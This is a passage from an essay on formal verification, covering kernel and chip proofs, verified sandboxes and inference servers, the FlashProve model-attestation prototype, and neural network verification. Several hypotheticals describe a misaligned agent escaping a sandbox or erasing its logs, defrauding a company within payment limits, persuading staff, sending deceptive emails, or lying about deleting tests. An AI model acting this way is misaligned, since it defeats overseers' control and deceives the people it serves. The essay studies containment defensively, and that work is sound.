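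Somebody also has to fix all the memory errors first. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that OpenAI's agents found 948 distinct flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. The work cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw, including drafted patches. Not all 948 need be memory errors, but the number suggests that Linux still had many in November 2026. At that price, repairing the code looks much cheaper than verifying it. More than 80% by the end of 2027 seems too high for Linux, because the largest published kernel verification by agents covers fewer than 7,000 lines.

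### Chips

A processor starts many instructions early while others wait for data, which is hard to reason about when several cores share memory. Suppose core A writes a message and then sets a flag, and core B reads the flag and then the message. If B fetches the message before it reads the flag, it can find the flag set and still get the old message. Some processor designs allow this and others forbid it, and programmers rely on each design's published rules.

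*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) proves that a design of this kind never shows a behaviour forbidden by its specification, a simpler machine that takes instructions in order. The theorem holds for any number of cores and any buffer size. AI agents wrote most of the proof. They also noticed that the team's description of the out-of-order design allowed forbidden results, gave examples, and proposed the right fix. They could change invariants and lemmas freely but needed the researchers' approval to change the design or the specifications.

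A proof of an entire commercial chip would also have to cover memory controllers, power management and connections to other devices, and it would not rule out manufacturing faults. But hardware companies have good reasons to pay for proofs, because a chip's design stops changing once production starts and mistakes are hard to repair afterwards. Of Irving's three forecasts, this one seems the most likely to come true. It also seems the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company might never publish the proof.

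### What larger programs might cost

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the effort needed to verify larger programs. The essay assumes that effort grows with the square of the code's size and starts from seL4, rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. A program of n lines then takes 20 × (n/10,000)² person-years, divided by however much AI speeds up the work. The essay sets the most effort anyone would put in at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that went into the Linux kernel. It concludes that verifying about 100,000 lines might be feasible without AI, 500,000 with a tenfold speed-up and a million with a hundredfold one.

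The table applies the essay's formula to several program sizes. The last column instead multiplies the code's length by xv6's rate of 0.084 person-years per thousand lines.

| Program | Lines | Person-years, square law, 10× speed-up | Person-years, square law, 100× speed-up | Person-years at xv6's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zlib (compression) | 55,000 | 60 | 6 | 5 |
| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | 490 | 49 | 13 |
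| A program of 200,000 lines | 200,000 | 800 | 80 | 17 |
| A program of a million lines | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 84 |
| Linux, all of it | 40,000,000 | 32 million | 3.2 million | 3,400 |

The essay judged that speed-ups of 3 to 10 times were the most plausible over the next few years. That range already looks too low, because verifying xv6 took about a twenty-seventh as much effort per line as verifying seL4. For large programs, however, the speed-up matters less than whether effort grows in proportion to program size or to its square. If it grows with the square, a million lines would take 24 times as much work as xv6's rate implies, even after a hundredfold speed-up. How effort grows depends on how well the program divides into separate parts. Separation logic helps to divide it, but nobody has yet tested it on a million lines of existing code.

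Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions for the xv6 project, or about 45 cents per line of code. They also rented several cloud machines. These expenses don't include their own time, some of which they spent typing 6,058 prompts.

The essay advises funders to start with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, such as zlib and SQLite. The startup &Truth and its competitors are more ambitious. According to Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, they are building AI systems that could verify software in hours or days, though training AI to verify code is much harder than training it to do mathematics.

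### Concurrency

The essay expressed doubt that AI would help much with concurrency, citing the multi-core version of seL4, which remains unverified. An earlier project to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which runs several operating systems on one machine, did not complete its proofs. The multi-core proof of xv6 largely removes the doubt for small kernels, since it covers even some shared variables that the code uses without a lock.

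Linux goes much further in avoiding locks. In a technique called read-copy-update, readers take no lock. A core that changes some data publishes a new copy and frees the old one only after every reader that might be using it has finished. No single core owns the data while this happens, so a proof needs more complex ownership rules than a lock does. Linux also runs on Arm processors, which reorder memory operations more freely than the model in the xv6 proof allows.

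### Keeping a proof current

A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the program. Quentin Ochem works at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. He had proved some code for copying memory securely, but seven years later the latest version of the prover could no longer prove it, even though the code was still correct. Automatic provers use rules of thumb to search for a proof within a time limit. A new version searches in a different order, so it may find some proofs faster and run out of time on others. The usual repair is to find the failing steps, allow more time, and add intermediate facts that guide the search.

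*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) reports that an agent repaired the proof of some old code in about an hour after a few high-level hints. Ochem had expected the work to take several days and had put it off for years. The agent then simplified the proof so that each step needed at most 120 seconds instead of 600. Running the prover took most of the hour. This was an easy case because the old code already contained both the specification and many of the reasons why it held. Ochem's company has an interest in the result, but the prover checked every repair.

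Proofs about machine code break more often because they contain addresses. If a programmer adds one four-byte instruction to a function, everything stored after it can move by four bytes, and the instructions that call the moved functions change too. Most of the affected proofs need only new numbers, but someone has to update them all.

During the xv6 project, the kernel's source changed 26 times. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure 25 of the updates:

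| | Agent time |
| --- | --- |
| Quickest update | 2 minutes |
| Median update | 35 minutes |
| Slowest update | 12.2 hours |
| All 25 updates | 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the project's total |

The median update needed two prompts from a person. In the slowest update, the C code had a new check, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses.

The maintainers of Linux's networking code handled 648 patches in one release cycle. At xv6's average of 1.6 hours per patch, updating the proofs for all of them would take about 1,000 hours of agent time, which several agents could complete within the cycle. Patches to a larger kernel would probably break more proofs each, so this estimate is low. A full check of the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. At the same rate, a full check of Linux would take that machine most of a year. Spreading the work over a thousand machines would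 reduce that to hours, and a port of the xv6 proof to Lean already checks about five times faster. Daily code changes are therefore a weaker objection to verification than they were in 2025, provided that most changes don't alter the specification.

### Reviewers, patches and adoption

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders cannot win by fixing flaws one at a time, because attackers with AI need to find only one. It calls proof "the last patch you need" for whole classes of bugs. Galois sells verification, but the figures on patching support the concern about relying on patches.

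Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without that check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

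Maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the reported flaws. That share will probably rise, because some reports were only days old and the 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check may include false alarms. But Anthropic says human checking is what limits the rate of reporting, and a released patch protects only the people who install it.

Linux has the same shortage of people. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) quotes the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski: "We are completely overwhelmed." Kicinski estimates that between a third and a half of the 648 networking patches were low-priority changes prompted by AI. Some maintainers now delete old drivers rather than keep repairing them, which would also leave less code to verify.

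AI-written fixes have begun to outnumber AI bug reports in BPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026). Torvalds, who leads Linux development, thinks most other areas haven't reached that point yet.

Proofs could make reviewing easier or harder, depending on the specification, which reviewers still have to read. The general theorem about xv6 depends on 6,660 lines of definitions, about as many lines as the kernel itself, plus the official description of the processor. Proofs of memory safety save more reviewing because the same specification applies to every later patch, so once maintainers have accepted it, they can stop looking for memory errors by hand.

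Even finished verified software can fail to find users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections, but its interface differs from that of the popular OpenSSL library, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. Some organisations are also slow to install anything new. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* cites medical devices, whose software updates need regulatory approval, and systems whose operators cannot tolerate an interruption. A proof completed in 2027 might therefore protect few machines before the 2030s. Irving's forecasts are about whether the proofs will exist and do not cover how many people will use the verified software.

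### Verify, translate, regenerate or choose small parts?

The great advantage of verifying existing code is that users don't have to change anything. Of the four strategies, only this one would directly fulfil Irving's forecast for Linux, but it also takes the most work, because C lets any function change almost any memory.

Translating the code into Rust removes much of that work, since Rust's compiler rejects most memory errors. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, said in a talk reported by SoylentNews that Rust would eliminate about 60% of the kernel's bugs. But he wants Rust only for new code and said "we don't want rewrites". Rust code can also contain "unsafe" sections that the compiler doesn't fully check, and one of the first Rust components in Linux had a memory bug.

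A proof can cover properties that Rust's compiler doesn't check. Runtime Verification (2026), a company, rewrote a small parser from Linux's webcam driver in Rust, compared the old and new versions by fuzzing, and then used Aeneas to translate the Rust version into Lean. Its work on Binder, which passes messages between Android programs, was harder. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports that Aeneas could not translate a union, a block of memory that can hold different kinds of data at different times. The engineers replaced it with a 40-byte array and added checks that every field was at the same position as in the real kernel.

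An alternative that takes less work is to keep the C code and add checks while it runs. *Is memory-safe Linux within reach?* proposes compiling most of the kernel with Fil-C, a C compiler that tests memory accesses and frees memory only when nothing refers to it. This could be ready sooner than a proof, but the kernel would run somewhat slower. When a test fails, the program has to stop, so an attacker who finds a memory error can still crash the machine. Irving's caveat about denial of service therefore still applies, and the checks don't prove that Linux has no memory errors.

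Chlipala prefers to regenerate all code regularly, along with its proofs. This works well for compilers, as Axon shows, because people can state a compiler's purpose without knowing its history. It works badly for old programs whose users depend on undocumented behaviour. In SymCrypt, Microsoft writes new cryptographic code in Rust and verifies it during development, without regenerating everything else.

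Verifying only small critical parts takes the least work. Besides zlib and SQLite, the cyber resilience essay suggests Firecracker, a 50,000-line program that separates customers' work in Amazon's cloud. But the rest of the system can undo the guarantee. All of Linux's kernel code shares one memory, so a faulty driver could overwrite the data of a verified WireGuard handshake. Small proofs therefore protect most when the verified part isolates the others from one another, as with seL4, Firecracker or the sandbox that runs untrusted programs. Verifying 50,000 lines of such code is feasible under every estimate above except the square law with little help from AI, and it would limit the damage that the millions of unverified lines it isolates can do.

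## What can verified software do for the safety of AI systems?

A language model is a file of weights, and almost everything around it is ordinary software. A server loads the weights, receives users' questions, runs the arithmetic on specialised chips and sends back replies. If the model works as an agent, other programs carry out its commands. All this code can have a specification, even if nobody can write one for the model.

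Theorems about the software that confines an AI system can be proved without understanding the model. A proof that no program in a sandbox can write to a file outside it covers every program that could run there, including an agent with any weights, even a badly misaligned one.

The think tank RAND examined the subject in a June 2026 study. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) frames the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.

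### From the chip to the sandbox

Accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic, hold the weights and users' data in memory while they work. A fault in a chip's access rules could expose both. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) includes a case study of one module in NVDLA, an open-source accelerator. The module receives requests to change the chip's settings and passes them on. A proof could guarantee that it never forwards an unauthorised request, so such requests would have no effect further inside the chip. A guarantee for the whole accelerator would need much more.

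A compiler turns the model into instructions for the chip. A proof like CompCert's would guarantee that the compiled model computes what its developers wrote, so users would get the same behaviour that safety evaluators tested. The specification is hard to write because chips round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) is 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to −100,000,000. A compiler that regroups additions to save time can therefore change a model's answers, so the specification has to forbid regrouping or limit how much the results may change.

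Inference servers run a trained model for many users at once. Keystone, a project with researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to build one with machine-checked guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds the project and argued in its call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the project wants to prevent attacks that make the service unavailable and failures to isolate users whose queries share a chip.

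Isolation and availability need separate theorems. For isolation, one could require that if Alice sends the same requests in two runs, she gets the same replies, whatever Bob sends. But servers group requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of additions, which occasionally changes a word in Alice's reply. The designers would have to fix the order of the arithmetic or prove something weaker, such as that no step in computing Alice's reply reads Bob's data. An availability theorem would guarantee that every accepted request gets an answer within a set number of steps, which requires a limit on how much work one user can demand.

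Theft of the weights is harder to specify. Every reply depends on them, so no useful server could satisfy a rule that nothing leaving the machine may depend on the weights. One could instead prove that the weights affect the outside world only through replies, and that the volume of replies stays under a cap. A model with 400 billion weights of four bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. If a verified gate released at most one gigabyte a day, getting an uncompressed copy out would take at least 200 days.

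RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that would protect models from hostile states by combining strict partitions, formal methods and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND considers the technology ready and recommends such centres for national security and emergency response, which make up a small part of AI use.

Access control decides who may load the weights, change the server's code or switch off an agent's logs. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud division discuss automated reasoning for checking such policies and, later, for guardrails on agents. Policies suit these methods because they are short and explicit, but a proof has to consider requests in sequence. Suppose a company has two rules:

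1. Members of the serving group may read the weights.
2. Members of the support group may add people to any group.

Support staff can read the weights by making two requests in a row, though no single request allows it. The company would want to prove that no sequence of requests gives anyone access to the weights unless two security officers have approved. The proof needs an invariant, as seL4's did, and the second rule breaks it, so the company can learn from the failed proof what to change. Access control failures were common among the flaws that Unit 42's system reported in open-source projects, so access control probably deserves more attention than it gets.

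A formally verified sandbox could guarantee that an agent reads and writes only the files it has been given, connects only to listed addresses, and cannot alter the record of its own actions. A misaligned agent could not then copy itself to an unlisted machine or erase that record. The proof usually assumes that the processor keeps programs' memory separate and that the compiler is correct, so the guarantee depends on both.

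### FlashProve

None of these proofs shows an outsider which model is running. A company could submit one model for evaluation and serve another, or an intermediary could swap in a cheaper one. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants paid particular attention to this problem. They judged that current methods could solve it and that a solution would be commercially useful. Developers also have a reason to want a solution, because it would expose tampering by insiders.

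Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, appeared on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) explains that it uses a zkSNARK, a kind of short cryptographic proof, in two stages. First the provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights that doesn't reveal them. Then it attaches a proof to each reply, which anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check.

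A scheme like this needs four properties. An honest proof always passes (completeness), and a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing (soundness). The proof reveals nothing beyond the claim (zero knowledge), and checking it takes far less work than the original calculation.

Random checks help explain how the last property is possible. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two 5,000-by-5,000 tables of whole numbers, A and B. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list r of 5,000 numbers, compute B·r and then A·(B·r), and compare the result with C·r, which takes 75 million multiplications. If the checker does all the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only remainders after division by p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. For a prime near 2⁶¹, that is less than one in a billion billion.

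The check works only with exact arithmetic, because rounding would make the two sides differ even when the claim is honest. FlashProve accordingly proves statements about a version of the model that uses whole numbers. Anthropic tested it on a four-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security gives the measurements:

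| | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Proving speed on one H100 graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof, without a graphics processor | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Preparing the fingerprint | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Graphics-processor time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times as much, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

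An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. The startup Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code.

Proving every reply, at 72 times the normal cost, is too expensive for most services. Customers could instead demand proofs for a random sample of replies, chosen after the provider has sent them. If a provider substitutes another model in a tenth of its replies, the chance that 50 random checks all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Proving one reply in a hundred would add 70% to 90% to the normal cost, which a bank or a government might accept.

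#### What the Lean proofs cover

The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The Lean verifier is slow and serves as a reference. A fast C++ verifier for everyday use agreed with the Lean one on every test proof but has no formal guarantee.

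The prover, the program that generates the proofs, is not formally verified. This doesn't weaken soundness, which holds against any prover, even a malicious one. But zero knowledge describes how an honest prover behaves, so a bug in the prover could leak information about the weights even though the theorem about the protocol is true. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights, a problem this version does not address.

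The team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code agree. The theorems are about the Lean protocol, and the team provides an interactive visualiser to help people check the Lean statements. The Lean verifier is the only runnable program directly connected to the theorems, so a cautious auditor could recheck disputed proofs with it instead of the C++ version.

#### Ordinary replies don't match

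FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than a normal conversation contains, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. It also assumes that the model always chooses its highest-scoring token, whereas chatbots usually choose with some randomness.

Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 replies generated with ordinary rounded arithmetic against the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every position. This can happen even if the two versions are very similar. If they agreed on 99% of tokens, a 500-token reply would match completely only 0.7% of the time, so we would expect about one match in 192.

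A looser check allows some departures from the top choice but gives a narrower guarantee. A provider that wants the full guarantee would have to serve the whole-number model. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services and describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact.

Trusted virtual machines require much less computation. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement of which software it started. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools of this kind for protecting both weights and users' data. The user has to trust the chip's maker, whereas a FlashProve user relies on cryptographic assumptions and the verifier. Formal verification complements trusted virtual machines, because the signed statement identifies the software and a machine-checked proof can show what that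 software does.

Even a flawless version of FlashProve would prove only which model produced a reply. A reply that gives dangerous medical advice would have a valid proof if the right model produced it. Infobae mentions that a company could use the system to certify that a particular model had approved its business plan. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the plan was good, or how many times the company had asked before getting that answer.

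### Permitted and harmful

Sandboxes have the same limitation. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and a proof guarantees that it can pay only listed suppliers and at most £1,000 a day. The agent could still spend £1,000 every day on goods that never arrive. The specification restricts only who is paid and how much, but whether a payment is harmful depends on facts outside the computer.

The company can tighten the rule so that each payment must match a delivery note signed by warehouse staff. That prevents this fraud, unless the agent persuades the staff to sign. Each such rule guards against a harm somebody has foreseen by giving a program a condition to check. Nobody can write one for a harm they haven't thought of, and a general assistant can act in far more ways than a payment system. An agent allowed to send emails can deceive people, and whether an email is deceptive depends on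 more than its text.

If the agent could not act on anything outside the sandbox, the proof would rule out almost all direct harm, but the agent would be of little use. Containment is therefore most convincing for narrow jobs, such as repairing code that people or a proof assistant will check before anyone runs it.

### Could verified tools replace general AI?

Some proposals go further by using AI mainly to produce verified software. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes "vericoding", in which people write a specification and an AI system writes both the program and its proof. On the benchmark Tegmark cites, AI systems succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. When the program already existed and only the proof was missing, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

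In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that such tools are "not actually a substitute" for work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used property-based testing library. He also criticises hopes of proving things about model weights, but his case against relying on tools has two separate parts.

One is that explicit programs won't outperform machine learning at the things it does best, so people will keep using general models for those tasks, and the risks of those models will remain. The progress of AI systems at writing proofs since 2024 only partly weakens this argument, because it has made verified software cheaper only where someone can state what the software should do. Nobody can write a usable specification for "translate this poem well" or "spot the tumour in this scan", which are the kinds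 of tasks people turned to machine learning for.

A tool can also easily become an agent. Someone asks the tool which action would be best and has it write the answer as commands for a robot. A short program runs the commands, reports the result to the tool and asks again. Hatfield-Dodds calls the difference between a tool and an agent "a trivial for-loop". Even if every component were verified, so that the loop provably never crashed and the robot provably received each command intact, that would not affect which commands the model chooses.

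The loop still has to run on some computer. If the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, every request passes through software that the developer controls, and access rules can limit what the loop may do. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without a sandbox, so the other safeguards on a model depend on protecting its weights. This argument doesn't apply where developers publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama.

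Defenders of formal methods often claim less than their critics suppose. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving that the AI meets it the "strawiest man", a position its author doesn't hold. *AI Security Priorities* accepts that verification "cannot eliminate all risks" but argues that securing just the parts of a system that people can define formally substantially reduces the ways an AI agent can exploit it. For example, if a proof rules out memory errors in an inference server, no agent, however capable, can use one to read another user's conversation, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

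Other risks would only be delayed. A sandbox that protects its logs gives developers a reliable record of a model's behaviour and time to correct the model before they give it more freedom. The delay is only as useful as the work they do in that time, and customers will press for agents that can do more. With each new permission, the specification allows some possible harms that it used to forbid, and the proof no longer protects against them. Hatfield-Dodds would keep verification as one safety method among several, which is compatible with nearly everything its defenders claim here. The main disagreement is with anyone who would spend less on making models trustworthy because the software around them has been proved correct.

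## Can the behaviour of a neural network be proved?

A sandbox limits what an AI system can do, whatever its weights are. Proving something about the system's own choices requires reasoning about the weights. Researchers have done this with small networks for about a decade and call it neural network verification. They check whether every input in a given region produces an output in a permitted set, a question with the same form as Hoare's P {Q} R. The region might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by a barely visible amount, and the permitted set might be every output that ranks "stop sign" first.

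Anyone who has the model can check its behaviour on a single input by running it, even if it has 400 billion weights. Proving how it behaves on every input in the region is hard.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

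1. Both differences lie between −1 and 1.
2. Replacing negative values with 0 puts h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to settle the question, since 2 is more than 1.5. The bound is loose because step 3 adds the largest value of h₁ to the largest value of h₂, although the two never occur together.

Splitting the region in two fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y ≤ 1 on the whole region, and the network meets its specification.

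In a larger network, a verifier may have to split on the sign of each hidden unit's input. Each split can double the number of cases, so n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Verifiers can avoid most of these cases. Over a small region, many units are always positive or always zero, so they need no split. Verifiers also bound units with sloping lines instead of intervals. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. So h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels the inputs and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. In deeper networks the lines lose some accuracy at each layer, and the verifier splits only where the bounds are still too loose.

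### The worst case

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violation exists in networks of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed violation quickly, but a method that could always quickly decide whether one exists would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

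One of those other problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition looks like "a or b or not c". A small network can encode any such puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. For "a or b or not c", compute 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)). The result is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails.
2. Add up the results. With m conditions, this first output equals m only if all of them hold.
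3. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output has to detect them. For each variable x, it adds x − 2·max(0, x − ½), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output m and the second output 0. A fast verifier for all such networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built on this principle from puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved them all. NP-completeness means that some networks will be too hard for any known method, but we can't infer from it how hard a particular network will be.

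### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a region, a set of permitted outputs and a time limit, often of about two minutes. A verifier solves a problem by proving that the property holds or by finding an input that violates it. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping lines and splitting. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table gives its results on six of the 24 problem sets:

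| Task | Weights in the network | Problems | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
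| Image recognition (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifiers have become much better at checking neural networks that advise aircraft. The first attempts at these problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

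The 94% counts each violation as a solved problem, so it does not measure how reliable the networks are. The sentence classifiers violated their specification in 662 of 1,080 cases. The figure also would not carry over to networks in general, because participants propose problems and vote on which ones count, and many tune their tools to them. Some proposers, however, remove the easy cases, which lowers the score.

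Most of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most work up to then had concerned the robustness of image classifiers. The range is now wider, and some problems in 2026 involved checking whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable, or whether a network's predictions for a power grid respect the limits of the transmission lines.

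Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. They trained one network, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each colour value. It classified 84% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66% would still be classified correctly under every such change. When they trained the same design for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57% and 35%.

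#### Wrong verdicts

A verifier's answer is weaker evidence than a proof checked in Lean. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, although real networks round their numbers.

The small transformers illustrate the risk. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers, because its designers removed most of the cases with known violations. A tool that always answered "holds" would therefore score very well. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every claim that a property holds to include a proof that a separate program could check.

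#### Compared with a language model

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million weights. Llama 4 Maverick, the model Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has about 2,900 times as many. The competition's transformers are a fairer comparison, since language models are transformers too. These have only two or three layers, and Llama 4 Maverick is more than five million times as large as the biggest of them. α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of the 200 questions about these small transformers.

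In a newer survey of 46 studies, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) found that scaling formal methods to large, complex models is a persistent problem. Another survey, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that formal tools work only on small networks so far, but predicts that people will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of weights.

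AI systems are already helping to build the verifiers. Two people used Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems and came second in 2026. But better tools don't stop the number of cases from growing exponentially.

Neural networks are hard to reason about because we lack a short explanation of why they behave as they do. Their size alone is not the obstacle, since a computer can read 400 billion weights quickly, and FlashProve's proofs already cover calculations that use them. The agents that verified xv6 could find invariants because programmers had built the kernel from parts with a purpose, such as a lock that protects a list. Nobody gave a network's individual weights a purpose, and even an agent that writes excellent proofs can succeed only if a proof of manageable length exists.

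### Why size is only half the trouble

Suppose a verifier could handle a network of any size. Someone would still have to choose the region and the permitted outputs.

Honesty is hard to specify formally. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether it deleted any tests, and it answers "No". That answer could be honest in one session and a lie in another, so a list of permitted answers can't specify honesty. For this question, one could add a reliable log of the session to the input and permit "No" only if the log shows no deletion. But if the user asks whether a bridge design is safe, no log contains the answer. An honest system would say what it believes, and nobody has defined belief in terms of a network's weights.

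The region is also hard to define for language. The sentence classifiers in the competition come from an attempt to do it, described by Ladner and colleagues. One of them has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot:

1. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers.
2. Software makes variants of the sentence with changed letters, changed words or a new phrasing, and turns those into numbers too.
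3. The researchers take the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. A verifier tries to prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the right class.

Many points in the box match no sentence, and a phrasing nobody generated may lie outside it. The proof also covers only the small network, not the language model that produced the numbers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has yet developed adequate mathematical models of how changes in wording affect meaning.

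### Compact proofs

One way to prove more about a network is to work out which algorithm its weights carry out and use that knowledge to shorten the proof. The attempt to work out the algorithm is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using it to shorten proofs about very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

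Gross and colleagues trained 151 single-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average, and all of them learned much the same method. A transformer assigns an amount of attention to each item in its input, and here each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its attention by about 3.4. In the list 5, 20, 17, 9, 20 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as 17. The model then copies the number with the most attention.

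Each theorem gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible lists. The proof first shows that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this type, then runs that calculation on the model's weights. The run is by far the longer part, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 ways of calculating a guaranteed minimum accuracy for small transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers. The longest calculation tries all 64⁴ possible lists, almost 17 million. A much shorter one checks only lists with at most three different numbers. For this kind of transformer, if the model is right on all the simpler lists that can be made from a list's own numbers while keeping its largest and last number, it must be right on the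 list itself. Still shorter calculations treat all numbers well below the largest one alike and assume the worst about them.

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
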